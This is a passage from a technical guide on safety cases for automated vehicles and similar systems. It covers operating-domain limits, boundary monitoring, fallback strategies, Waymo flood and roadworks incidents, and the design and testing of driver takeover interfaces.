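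The developers set the limits at 95 km/h on dry roads and 80 km/h on wet ones. The car then stops in about 83 metres on a dry road and 82 metres on a wet one, which leaves a margin of 17 or 18 metres. On a dry road, this margin covers any one of detection at 83 metres instead of 100, a delay of 1.1 seconds, or braking at only about 4 m/s², perhaps because of worn tyres or a heavy load.

The margin covers any one of these shortfalls but not all of them together. If the camera detects the lorry at 90 metres, the car takes 0.7 seconds to react, and it brakes at 4.5 m/s², it needs 96 metres to stop and hits the lorry at about 26 km/h. The developers therefore need to know how often such shortfalls coincide, as worn tyres and a heavy load may well do on a holiday weekend. Hawkins and colleagues say that developers who calculate a safe distance from assumed braking and friction must validate those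 assumptions and document them in the safety case.

The wet-road limit of 80 km/h assumes a detection distance of 100 metres, but spray from other vehicles may shorten that distance. If it falls to 75 metres, the highest speed that allows a stop on a wet road is 76 km/h. The developers therefore have to measure detection in spray rather than reuse the dry-road figure.

The pair of limits also works only if the car can detect that the road is wet. A car at 95 km/h on a wet road would hit the lorry at about 34 km/h. A rain sensor is not a reliable way to detect this, because the road stays wet after the rain stops. Osborne and Hawkins advise developers to monitor the conditions that directly affect safety, such as lost friction or a blocked sensor, instead of rain, which is only one of their causes. The car can estimate friction from small differences in wheel speed, or it can keep to 80 km/h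 until it has evidence that the road is dry.

The calculation covers only vehicles that the camera detects, and the design still relies on the radar for those it misses. A drawback of the limits is that at 80 or 95 km/h the car travels at about the speed of the lorries, so faster traffic has to overtake it. To raise the dry limit to 130 km/h with the same 17-metre margin, the developers would need evidence that the camera detects vehicles at about 165 metres.

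### Reduced domains after a partial failure

The limits so far assume that everything on the car works. Hawkins and colleagues define a reduced operating domain as a set of extra restrictions that apply under stated conditions, often after a component fails. In their example, a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors keeps to a low maximum speed, so that it can carry its passengers to a safe place using only its short-range sensors, without a higher risk of collision.

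The stopping formula gives the upper limit for that speed. If the remaining sensors detect obstacles at 30 metres, with the same delay and dry-road braking as before, the highest speed that allows a stop is 54 km/h, and the margin must be subtracted from this. Driving at the reduced speed may be a good solution for a shuttle on a quiet road. On a motorway, a car travelling at less than 50 km/h is a hazard to the traffic behind it, so the motorway feature's reduced domain should also limit how far the car can drive, for example to the next exit or lay-by.

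Colwell and colleagues tied operating restrictions only to failures in the system. Osborne and Hawkins extend this proposal to include restrictions required by the surroundings, or by a combination of surroundings and system failures. In one of their examples, a light level of 11 lux or less is dangerous if both the lamps ahead of the vehicle and its infrared camera have failed, because the vehicle is then effectively blind. An analyst who considered each of these events separately might miss the danger.

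Developers can narrow what the system does instead of narrowing its domain. SACE gives the example of a car that enters emergency roadworks on a highway. The car can narrow its domain by continuing to drive itself at a lower speed. It can also narrow its capability by keeping its normal speed but only holding the lane, leaving everything else to the driver, or it can do both. In a second example, an automatic insulin pump that loses its connection to the patient's records stops changing the dose by itself until the connection returns or a member of staff acts.

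The choice between narrowing the domain and reducing the capability depends on whether somebody is ready to take on the work that the system gives up. A nurse on an intensive-care ward can adjust an insulin pump, provided that the pump alerts her. The driver using the motorway feature may be watching a film when the roadworks begin, and if the car then only holds its lane, nobody is braking for the queue ahead. The developers should narrow the domain first, by slowing the car, and reduce the capability only after the driver has taken over. Even then, a driver who knows that the car is still steering may assume that it is still braking, so this strategy needs its own evidence from tests with drivers.

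### How limits go wrong

Some limits depend on a condition that the system cannot measure. In a SACE example, an agricultural robot may work in rain but not in snow. On a cold day the rain turns to sleet and then to snow, and the robot cannot tell when it has left its domain. Developers can often solve this problem by choosing a measurable substitute that errs on the safe side. For example, they could forbid the robot to work in any precipitation below 3 °C. The robot would lose some hours of safe work in cold rain, but it could keep to the limit using a thermometer and a rain sensor.

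Regulators can require measurable limits. The original version of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), since amended, lets manufacturers of fully automated vehicles set the operating domain. But it requires the vehicle to recognise conditions including rain, snow, fog, light intensity, time of day, lane markings and road category. A manufacturer can still choose a generous rain limit, but it must be one the vehicle can detect.

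Developers may also set a limit to exclude failures they already know about. Suppose the camera function misses three stopped vehicles in 3,000 tests, all of them under overhead sign gantries. Three misses give an upper bound of about 0.26% on the miss rate. If the developers now exclude gantries from the domain and delete those tests, no misses remain, and the bound appears to fall to 0.1%. But they chose the exclusion because they had seen the results, so the remaining tests are no longer a fair sample. The cause may be the gantry's shadow, in which case bridges will produce the same misses. Before claiming the lower figure, the developers need to explain the failures and run new tests within the new limits.

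If the maker responds to a crash in service by blocking the feature only at the junction where the crash happened, the triggering condition may still exist at many other junctions.

An operating domain can have gaps in the middle. SACE describes an image-recognition system for tumours that is valid for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, because the training data covered only those ages. Busy clinic staff could easily remember this as "40 to 85" and use the system on a patient of 55. The maker can collect data for the missing ages or have the software check the patient's date of birth. It can also drop the 40 to 45 group and specify 65 to 85, which is easier to remember and excludes only six years of the valid range.

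Gaps in operating limits are harder to notice when the conditions depend on one another. SACE illustrates this dependence with a vehicle that may drive in fog only by day, below 60 mph and with at least 10 metres of visibility. A car that relies on cameras cannot stop within 10 metres from anywhere near 60 mph, even though each condition sounds restrictive on its own. With the delay and dry-road braking assumed for the motorway feature, it could travel at only about 28 km/h and still stop in that distance. Developers should derive such limits together from the stopping distance.

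A domain with enough exceptions becomes impossible for a person to follow. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refined the limits of their parking system by fitting a decision tree, a set of branching yes-or-no rules, to simulation results. This produced seven rules with thresholds such as a speed of 43.79 km/h and a visibility of 4,828.34 metres. As printed, two of the rules contradict each other. With the same lighting, visibility and sun angle, one rule places a car travelling at 60 km/h on a dry day outside the domain and the other places it inside. In heavy rain at that speed, another rule excludes the car when visibility is above 2,615 metres but allows it when visibility is worse. Clearer air is unlikely to be more dangerous, so this boundary probably reflects the particular simulations the team ran.

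These rules are meant for a computer that monitors the domain, and a computer can apply seven rules as easily as one. But an assessor still has to judge whether each rule makes physical sense, and the maker still has to tell users when the feature will work. Developers can keep the detailed boundary for internal analysis and publish a simpler one that lies entirely inside it. SACE gives the example of a drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but uses a single limit of 12 km/h. The single limit reduces flying time somewhat but is easy to apply.

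### Limits in aviation and shipping

Aircraft makers have set limits from test evidence for decades. An aircraft's flight manual lists approved limits, such as maximum speeds, weights and altitudes, which pilots must observe. For many years, US rules for light aircraft capped the never-exceed speed at 90% of the highest speed demonstrated in flight tests. A red line on the airspeed indicator shows the pilot this limit. The motorway feature has nearly the same margin, since 95 km/h is about 90% of 105 km/h.

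Many flight manuals also state a maximum demonstrated crosswind, the strongest in which test pilots landed the aircraft. Unless the manual lists it as a limitation, pilots may land in a stronger crosswind if they judge it safe. This leeway is reasonable because engineers understand how an aircraft responds to wind and can predict the effect of a few more knots. They have no comparable theory for predicting how a learned function will respond to a change in conditions. A detector that works in 4 mm of rain per hour may get slightly worse at 5 mm or fail completely, so its developers should treat the heaviest rain covered by the evidence as a firm limit.

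The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, uses the term operational envelope in its code for autonomous ships. The envelope combines the conditions in which a ship may operate with how people or the system control it in those conditions. For example, a ship might navigate by itself in open water but need its crew in a harbour. An ODD for a road vehicle usually describes only the conditions in which the automation may run, whereas an envelope also shows who must be ready to take control outside those conditions.

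A badly placed operating limit can make a system hand over control repeatedly. In a SACE example, a ship may navigate by itself only where the channel is wide enough. In a seaway of varying width, it would repeatedly hand control to the crew and take it back. To avoid this, the operator can choose a route through wider channels or keep the crew in control for the whole passage.

In June 2025, the IMO agreed a timetable for adopting the code as a voluntary text in May 2026, with a mandatory version to take effect on 1 January 2032. Until then, an assessor has to establish which version, if any, the ship's flag state applies.

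## Recognising a limit in operation and reaching a safe state

The developers of the motorway feature have set a rain limit of 3 mm per hour, and the safety case now needs evidence that the feature will not operate in heavier rain. The car can block the feature from switching on above the limit, it can monitor the rain throughout the journey, or the maker can leave the decision to the driver.

### Three ways to enforce a limit

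Refusing activation works well for conditions that stay the same during use. A device that photographs the retina can check the patient's age and the camera model before it takes a picture, since neither will change during the examination. The evidence comes mostly from ordinary software tests, in which the maker tries each excluded condition and shows that the device refuses to start. The maker also has to show that the data it checks are correct, because a mistyped date of birth can make the device accept a patient it should refuse.

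Geofencing, which confines a vehicle to permitted areas on a digital map, is the same kind of check. California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Local officials will be able to use geofencing to limit access to certain areas during emergencies, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026). Such a closure protects only the vehicles that receive it in time.

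A check at activation is a poor guide to whether it will rain an hour later, so the motorway feature also needs automatic monitoring. The developers have to show that the car measures the right quantity, recognises the boundary soon enough, and then responds safely.

Relying on the user to enforce a limit takes the least engineering but requires the most evidence about people. The maker must show that users know the limit, can perceive the condition, notice it while they are busy, and then stop using the system. A drone pilot who reads a wind gauge before take-off may do all of this. A driver cannot tell 3 mm of rain per hour from 5 mm by eye, and a driver watching a film may not notice the rain at all. The safety case for the motorway feature therefore cannot rely on the driver to enforce the rain limit, although the handbook should still explain it.

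### Recognising the boundary

York's SACE guidance devotes a stage to operation outside the system's operating domain. Hawkins and colleagues assume that no system can recognise the boundary of its domain perfectly. Developers therefore have to choose an interpretation of the boundary that the system can check with its own sensors, and justify the difference between that interpretation and the actual boundary.

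The drone that works to a wind limit of 12 km/h instead of 15 has a margin of 3 km/h, which must cover errors in the wind sensor and the delay before the drone reacts. If the drone measures average wind, the maker must also check the gusts. At an average of 12 km/h, the drone stays within its gust limit of 20 km/h only if gusts are below about 1.7 times the average, which may not be true beside tall buildings.

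A system that relies on a measurable substitute, or proxy, needs evidence that the proxy stays on the safe side of the limit. In another SACE example, a car has a maximum permitted rainfall and a rain sensor that controls its automatic wipers. The car treats the wipers' switch to rapid as its boundary, which Hawkins and colleagues consider acceptable because the switch happens at a lower rainfall than the limit. The maker has to make sure that this stays true. If a later software update delays the rapid setting because drivers find it annoying, it also moves the safety boundary, and the engineers responsible for the wipers may not know that.

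The margin also has to cover the time the car and driver need to react. Suppose the motorway feature averages its rain readings over 20 seconds and the driver takes another 10 seconds to resume control (illustrative figures). The car then drives itself for 30 seconds after the rain passes 3 mm per hour. Its test evidence ends at 4 mm per hour, so the margin is sufficient only if the rainfall rate rises by no more than 2 mm per hour each minute. The rate can rise much faster when a car drives into the edge of a thunderstorm, so the car should slow down by itself as soon as the readings climb sharply.

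Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to examine at least four cases: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it outwards, approaching it from outside, and re-entering. In each case the system can recognise the boundary too early or too late, miss it entirely, or report a boundary that does not exist. It can also keep its last conclusion for too long or too short a time.

It can be dangerous for a system to recognise too late that it has left its operating limits, or to decide too early that it has returned to them. If the motorway feature decides too early that a shower has ended, it offers to drive while its camera still faces heavy spray. When the rain hovers around 3 mm per hour, a car that reacts to every reading will hand control back and forth every few minutes. Developers can prevent this with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for leaving and returning. For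 example, the feature could stop at 3 mm per hour and become available again only after five minutes below 2 mm per hour. The driver loses some use of the feature, but this is safer than making it available too early.

Testing can only sample a complicated boundary, so Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding simulation and analysis. Some boundaries also involve conditions other than weather. In one of their examples, an accident closes a motorway and diverts the traffic onto a minor road. The car has to recognise that it has left its domain, although the other vehicles, the lane markings and the light may look much the same as a minute earlier.

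### Moving between four states

SACE models these changes with four states, according to whether the system is inside its domain and whether it is operating autonomously. For the motorway feature they are:

| | Inside the limits | Outside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives | Normal use of the feature | Higher risk, with no test evidence |
| The driver drives | The feature is available | The feature must refuse to start |

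The analysts examine how each possible move between these states could be unsafe. When rain reaches a car that is driving itself, the car moves into the higher-risk state, and the developers should expect it to leave again soon, either by driving out of the rain or by handing over control. Hawkins and colleagues say that if a system deliberately tries to get back inside its limits, developers need to verify that behaviour as well.

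When a car is outside its operating limits and the driver is in control, it should never switch to driving itself. SACE treats such a switch as a system error in detection or processing. In the corresponding test for the motorway feature, a driver presses the button in heavy rain, and the feature must stay off.

SACE says that handover from inside the limits "should be safe" if it succeeds within an appropriate time. For handover from outside the limits, the same table says only that the move should be safe and removes a high-risk operation. An assessor should apply the time condition there too, because a driver who has been watching a film will find it harder to take over in heavy rain than on a dry road. Elsewhere in the guidance, Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's lateral control.

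### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Rain sensors and maps can check only the conditions that somebody listed. To help detect others, developers can add an out-of-distribution detector, which is designed to identify inputs that differ significantly from the training data. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on models that estimate their own uncertainty, describes how such detectors use these estimates. The detector scores each input by how unusual it appears, and the system flags inputs whose scores pass a threshold.

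Some detectors base the score on the network's confidence. If the camera function gives a shape almost equal scores as a lorry, a bridge and a road sign, the detector flags the image as suspicious. Others measure how far the features of a new image lie from those of the training images. Features are the numbers that the network computes before it reaches an answer.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that neither kind of score shows whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. An uncertainty score shows only that the network is unsure, and a feature-distance score shows only that its internal features are atypical. A half-hidden van may leave the network unsure even though the training data contain thousands of them. Conversely, a network that has learned only to separate cars from lorries may compute ordinary car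 features for a horsebox lying on its side. The best way to measure distance also depends on what the unfamiliar inputs look like, and developers do not have those inputs in advance. The paper concludes that some errors are inherent in these methods, so tuning the threshold cannot remove them.

Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar input a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The result depends heavily on the test sets. *Epistemic Deep Learning* uses photographs of house numbers as an unfamiliar set, and a detector could distinguish those from pictures of traffic but not 5 mm of rain from 3 mm. A published AUROC therefore cannot be used as the error rate for a motorway camera.

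An AUROC also does not show how often the detector would raise a false alert at the threshold the car uses. Researchers often choose a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. If the motorway camera takes ten images a second, a detector with that threshold wrongly flags about 1,800 familiar images an hour. To keep to one false alert per 100 hours, it could flag only one familiar image in 3.6 million. Requiring five flags in a row would reach roughly that rate only if the images were independent, but an unusual lorry that triggers one flag will still be in view half a second later.

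Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not enforce the operating limits, because it covers only the domain of the camera function, and most of the limits belong to the domain of the whole car. The road may be icy at 1 °C, well below the feature's temperature limit, while the camera image shows an ordinary winter morning of a kind common in the training data. An image can also be unfamiliar when the car is within every limit, for example because of an unusual advertisement on a trailer on a dry, bright motorway. The car therefore needs both checks and should respond to them differently. The feature must stop driving if a limit is breached, but an unfamiliar image may justify only a lower speed until another sensor confirms what is ahead.

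Bloomfield and colleagues separate such checks in their template for a safety monitor, with different guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose combining them. Their parking system would feed measured conditions such as rain, fog and light, together with the object detector's uncertainty, into a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another. The network would continually estimate how likely the detector is to be right, with a variance that shows how certain the estimate is. A combined score can show that moderate rain and moderate detector uncertainty are dangerous together. But it can also let high detector confidence outweigh a breached limit, so the developers should keep the firm limits as separate rules.

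### How many alerts are true

Exits from the limits are rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose the motorway feature truly leaves its limits once in 500 hours of use, the monitor detects 99% of these exits, and it raises one false alert per 100 hours. All three figures are illustrative. In 500 hours the driver receives on average 0.99 true alerts and 5 false ones, so the share of alerts that are true is:

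0.99 / (0.99 + 5) = 0.165

About one alert in six is true. Reducing false alerts would raise this share much more than improving detection, because even a monitor that caught every exit would raise it only to 16.7%. At one false alert per 1,000 hours, about two alerts in three would be true. For nine in ten to be true, the monitor could raise only one false alert in about 4,500 hours.

A driver who uses the feature for 500 hours a year gets about six alerts and finds that five had no apparent cause. The sixth may not look any different, since most exits end without an accident and a driver cannot see that the rain has passed 3 mm per hour. That driver could reasonably conclude that the alerts mean little and respond to them late. Late responses can cancel out the benefit of a sensitive monitor. If drivers respond in time to 80% of alerts from the monitor above, it protects them in 79% of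 exits. Suppose a less sensitive monitor detects only 90% of exits but raises a false alert once in 1,000 hours, and drivers therefore respond in time to 95% of its alerts. It would protect them in 86% of exits. These response rates are invented, and the developers would have to measure the real ones with drivers who have lived with the false alerts for some time.

They can also reduce the number of alerts by letting the car act on weak evidence without involving the driver. It might slow from 95 to 80 km/h when the rain sensor and camera disagree, and issue a takeover request only when both indicate heavy rain. Slowing down has its own risks in traffic, but it does not require the driver's attention.

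At the same rates, 100,000 cars that each use the feature for 500 hours a year would leave its operating limits 100,000 times a year, and the monitors would miss 1,000 of those exits. In those 1,000 cases, the car would issue no takeover request and begin no fallback.

The developers need different tests for the two rates. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 hours of ordinary driving without a false alert would support the claim of at most one per 100 hours. Showing 99% detection takes 300 exits without a miss. At one exit in 500 hours, collecting them in ordinary driving would take 150,000 hours, so the developers have to stage most of them. They also have to vary the exits, because 300 runs under the same sprinkler on a test track are nearly the same test repeated.

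### Fallback when nobody takes over

Fallback is what the system does by itself to reach a safer state when it leaves its limits, fails, or gets no response from the user. SACE uses the term minimum risk strategy for the wider plan, which may include a handover to a person. The simplest strategy is to return to the domain. For example, an underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep can rise again. A car that is outside its domain because of rain cannot stop the rain, so it needs another strategy. A satellite that loses contact with the ground switches to a safe mode, in which it turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at the Earth and waits for commands.

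Stopping puts a road vehicle in a safe state only if the place where it stops is safe. The same applies to landing in SACE's example, where severe weather has blown a drone out to sea and landing could mean losing it in the water. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway becomes a stationary vehicle that other drivers have to detect, and one that stops in rising water may be unable to leave. The motorway feature should therefore choose whether to stop in its lane, move to the hard shoulder or continue slowly to a lay-by, depending on where the car is and which of its systems still work.

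Fallback also has to work in the conditions where developers have the least evidence. When heavy rain takes the feature outside its domain, the camera must still help to find the hard shoulder. SACE asks developers to describe the important features of the environment outside the domain and analyse the hazards there, but accepts that people can analyse only what they can imagine. For heavy rain, the developers could run detection tests specifically for fallback. If these show that the camera detects stopped vehicles at 50 metres, the stopping-distance formula gives a maximum speed of 61 km/h on a wet road, before any margin.

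The fallback tests can be less demanding than those for normal driving because the car spends only two minutes in every 500 hours in this state, or one part in 15,000. This argument applies to the average risk across all journeys, but the people in and around the car during those two minutes are the ones exposed to the risk. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the engineers who judge such a risk acceptable are usually not the people who bear it, and ask for a written record of the basis for the judgement.

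### Driverless taxis in floods and roadworks

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo driverless taxi reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that might be impassable, and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the US road-safety regulator. The car ended up in Salado Creek in San Antonio, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

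SACE uses a flash flood as its example of an exit that a vehicle cannot anticipate. In San Antonio, however, the car recognised the danger but did not respond safely. It could have passed a test of flood detection alone. The developers also needed evidence that the car would stop before the water or take another route.

On the same day, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars may operate, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads with a raised risk of flooding. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles and described this restriction as an interim remedy while it developed a final one. The restriction used weather and location as a proxy, replacing the car's own assessment of the water in front of it.

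The proxy failed a month later, when an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta during storms on 20 May. The company halted service in five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the flooding began before the National Weather Service had sent a flash flood advisory, and that such alerts are only one of its inputs. It did not answer the newspaper's question about flooding from a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict. The fallback itself may have put another car in the water. A passenger told the newspaper that her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park.

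Waymo's cars had similar trouble with roadworks, which are also missing from the motorway feature's stored map. In April, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), also filed by Waymo, attributes these entries to the cars failing to recognise the zones, wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated the software so that cars recognise the zones better and slow down when they may be in one. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

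*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, without collisions or injuries according to the company. On 11 November, California's regulator barred driverless Waymo cars from all the state's freeways, noting that the latest incidents came after the corrective actions for those in May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide. This restriction is much easier to support with evidence than the software update was, because the cars need only a reliable map of which roads are freeways and do not have to recognise cones or signs.

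### A power cut that affected the whole fleet

In December 2025 a power cut in nearly a third of San Francisco switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, so they could handle a single failed signal. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the power cut and that requests for confirmation spiked. The backlog delayed responses, and some waiting cars added to the congestion.

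A queue of this kind can grow quickly. Suppose a support centre can answer 300 requests an hour and usually receives 60. If a power cut raises demand to 600 an hour, 600 cars will be waiting after two hours, and a car that joins the queue then will wait two hours for an answer. Tests with one car at one dark traffic signal would have shown an answer within seconds. The safety case has to include a shared cause, such as a power cut, as its own scenario and state how many requests the centre can handle at once.

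Waymo paused the service, instructed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It said it was giving the cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross dark traffic signals more decisively. The cars should then need fewer confirmations, but Waymo has to show that they make the right decision in cases where they previously requested confirmation.

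Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, a further problem caused by stopping each car separately. Clearing them could mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult when the automation and the remote staff treat every car as independent. A fleet operator therefore needs a fallback plan for the fleet as well as one for each car, and has to test the fleet plan with many cars stopping in the same streets at once.

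## Designing and testing the interface for supervision and takeover

The developers of the motorway feature rely on the driver to take over when the camera cannot detect worn lane markings. The car issues a takeover request with a chime and holds its lane for ten seconds while the driver resumes control. The safety case needs evidence that ordinary drivers using this interface can take over within that time, including those who were watching a film when the chime sounded.

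### The task, second by second

Designers start with a task analysis, which breaks the job into what the user must notice, understand, decide and do, and assigns a time to each step. The table shows this analysis for the worn markings, using illustrative times.

| Step | What the driver does | Typical time | Slow time | What the interface can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears the chime, sees the film stop | 0.5 s | 1.5 s | Use sound and vibration as well as light |
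| Look up | Looks at the road and the mirrors | 1 s | 2 s | Blank the film |
| Get ready | Puts things down, takes the wheel, finds the pedals | 1.5 s | 3.5 s | Keep the seat within reach of the controls |
| Understand | Works out where the lane runs and who is alongside | 2 s | 4 s | Give the reason: "lane markings lost" |
| Decide and act | Steers | 0.5 s | 1.5 s | Release the steering smoothly |

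The typical times add up to 5.5 seconds, which is within the ten seconds available, but the slow ones add up to 12.5. At 95 km/h, the car covers 264 metres in ten seconds. A laptop on the driver's knees could delay the first three steps together, which would make a slow takeover more likely than if the delays were unrelated. The developers therefore have to time the whole sequence with real people instead of adding up the averages for each step.

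The same analysis gives very different time budgets for other systems. A nurse may be two rooms away when an insulin pump's alarm sounds. On an autonomous ship at night, the "get ready" step may include waking up, dressing and climbing to the bridge, and the officer's eyes then need several minutes to adapt to the dark. An interface cannot shorten these steps much, so the system has to alert the person earlier or operate for longer without help.

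### Confusion, inattention and lost skill

People can fail at the task because they are wrong about who is in control. In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck the sea wall in front of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The NTSB found that the pilot flying had unintentionally switched off automatic airspeed control, and that the crew did not adequately monitor the falling speed. A driver would make the equivalent mistake with the motorway feature by pressing the button in heavy rain, failing to notice that the feature had not switched on, and picking up a book, which would leave nobody driving the car.

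Attention also fades when there is little to do. In Norman Mackworth's 1948 study, *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, subjects watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. A driver who supervises a good Level 2 system has a similar job, with even rarer events.

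Drivers who keep their eyes on the road may still fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had drivers supervise a highly reliable system on a test track for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it, so a gaze camera would have rated them as attentive. They apparently expected the car to deal with the object.

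Loss of skill is harder to measure because it happens over months or years. *Ironies of Automation* (Lisanne Bainbridge, 1983) pointed out that an operator who rarely controls a process by hand gets out of practice, yet has to take over in abnormal conditions, which demand more skill than usual. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures.

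If the same holds for drivers, a user of the motorway feature will still be able to steer after a year but may be worse at understanding the traffic around the car. That would lengthen the "understand" step, which already takes the longest. The comparison with airline pilots is only suggestive, because pilots have far more training and private drivers still drive by hand on every trip to the motorway.

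### How long drivers take

In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds across the studies and averaged about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when the alert used sound or vibration instead of light alone, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. The analysis found no consistent effect of age.

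A developer cannot conclude that a ten-second budget is enough just because it exceeds 2.7 seconds. Many of the experiments presented an emergency, and drivers take longer when they have more time. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to resume control with no emergency, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A time budget based on urgent tests would therefore be too short for some drivers who are behaving sensibly.

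The safety case also depends on the slowest drivers, not the average. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread of takeover times grows with the mean, so anything that slows the average driver slows the slowest drivers even more. To illustrate, suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. With a mean of 5 seconds and a standard deviation of 2, about 2.3% of drivers would take longer than 10 seconds. If reading on a phone raised the mean to 6 seconds and the standard deviation to 3, that share would be about 9.4%, roughly four times as high.

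### Why reaction time understates recovery time

Takeover time usually means the time until the driver first touches the wheel, brakes or steers. A driver can do any of these before understanding what is happening. In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues found that drivers who had five seconds' warning of an obstacle reacted sooner than drivers who had seven, but their reactions were generally of poorer quality. Judged by reaction time alone, the shorter warning would have seemed the better design.

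The figure of around 35 seconds cited in York's SACE guidance comes from research of this kind. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues used a driving simulator in Leeds, where the automation handed back control either every six minutes or when the driver had been looking away from the road. Drivers controlled the car better after the regular handovers, but after either kind they needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise its position in the lane.

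At 95 km/h the motorway car covers about 920 metres in 35 seconds. If it releases the steering after ten seconds, the driver covers the last 660 metres with less than normal control. Unsteady steering may do no harm on an empty, straight road, but it matters more beside a lorry in a roadworks lane. The developers should therefore record how far the car wanders in its lane, how close it comes to other vehicles and whether the driver checks the mirrors, and compare each result with the same person's ordinary driving. They can also reduce the demand on the driver by keeping some steering support active after the handover, but the driver must then understand that the support is only partial.

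### Mode display, alerts, monitoring and lockout

A mode display has to show at a glance whether the driver or the system is driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, an entry on a website that summarises vehicle-regulation documents, describes a diagram proposed for UN guidance that distinguishes "off", "standby" and "active", and places "available" inside standby. In the available state, the car may be checking whether it is within its operating domain, but no feature is driving. With the motorway feature, a driver who mistakes "available" for "active" looks away while nobody is driving. The two states should therefore differ in several ways, such as colour, position and sound, because a small change to one icon is easy to overlook and some drivers cannot distinguish the colours.

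Many cars with a Level 3 feature will also have a Level 2 assistant that steers but needs constant supervision. If the two share a button and a steering-wheel symbol, the driver has to remember which one is on. Developers can test whether drivers know by pausing a simulator at random moments and asking who is responsible for braking. They should separately count the times a driver answers "the car" when the right answer is "me", because this mistake is much more dangerous than the opposite one, which makes the driver needlessly careful.

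Alerts can come in stages. When the need for a takeover is predictable, such as at the end of the mapped motorway, the motorway feature can give the driver a quiet notice a minute ahead. At the takeover request, it stops the film, flashes the light on the steering wheel and sounds the chime. If the driver has not responded after four seconds, it makes the chime louder and vibrates the seat, and after ten seconds it begins its fallback. The early notice gives the driver time to finish a sentence and put down a cup. It has little value if it comes so often that drivers ignore it, so the monitor's false alert rates matter here too.

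User monitoring checks whether the driver can respond. A camera can measure gaze direction, head position, blinking and eye closure, while sensors in the seat and belt detect whether the driver is in place. Open eyes are evidence that the driver is awake, and an upright posture is evidence that the driver can reach the wheel, but neither is evidence that the driver understands the situation. Monitoring for a Level 3 feature need not require the driver to watch the road, but it must detect a driver who is asleep, fully reclined or in the back of the vehicle.

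The monitor also has operating limits. CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, commented on planned UN requirements for systems that warn drowsy or inattentive drivers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, CLEPA wanted tests to include ordinary glasses and facial hair among the common obstructions, and the system to tell the driver when its performance is degraded. Both would be useful for the motorway feature, which should not start if its camera cannot see the driver's eyes.

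CLEPA saw no need for a measure of specificity, the share of attentive drivers whom the monitor correctly leaves alone. This would be a serious omission in a safety case, because a monitor that warned everybody all the time would detect every inattentive driver, but its owners would soon cover the camera to stop the warnings.

A lockout disables the feature for a while after misuse. It gives drivers a reason to respond to warnings and takes the feature away from people who repeatedly defeat the monitor. The car can apply it only after the driver has taken control or the car has stopped, since switching off the automation is dangerous when nobody is ready to drive. Weak checks on driver engagement were central to Tesla's recall of Autopilot in December 2023.

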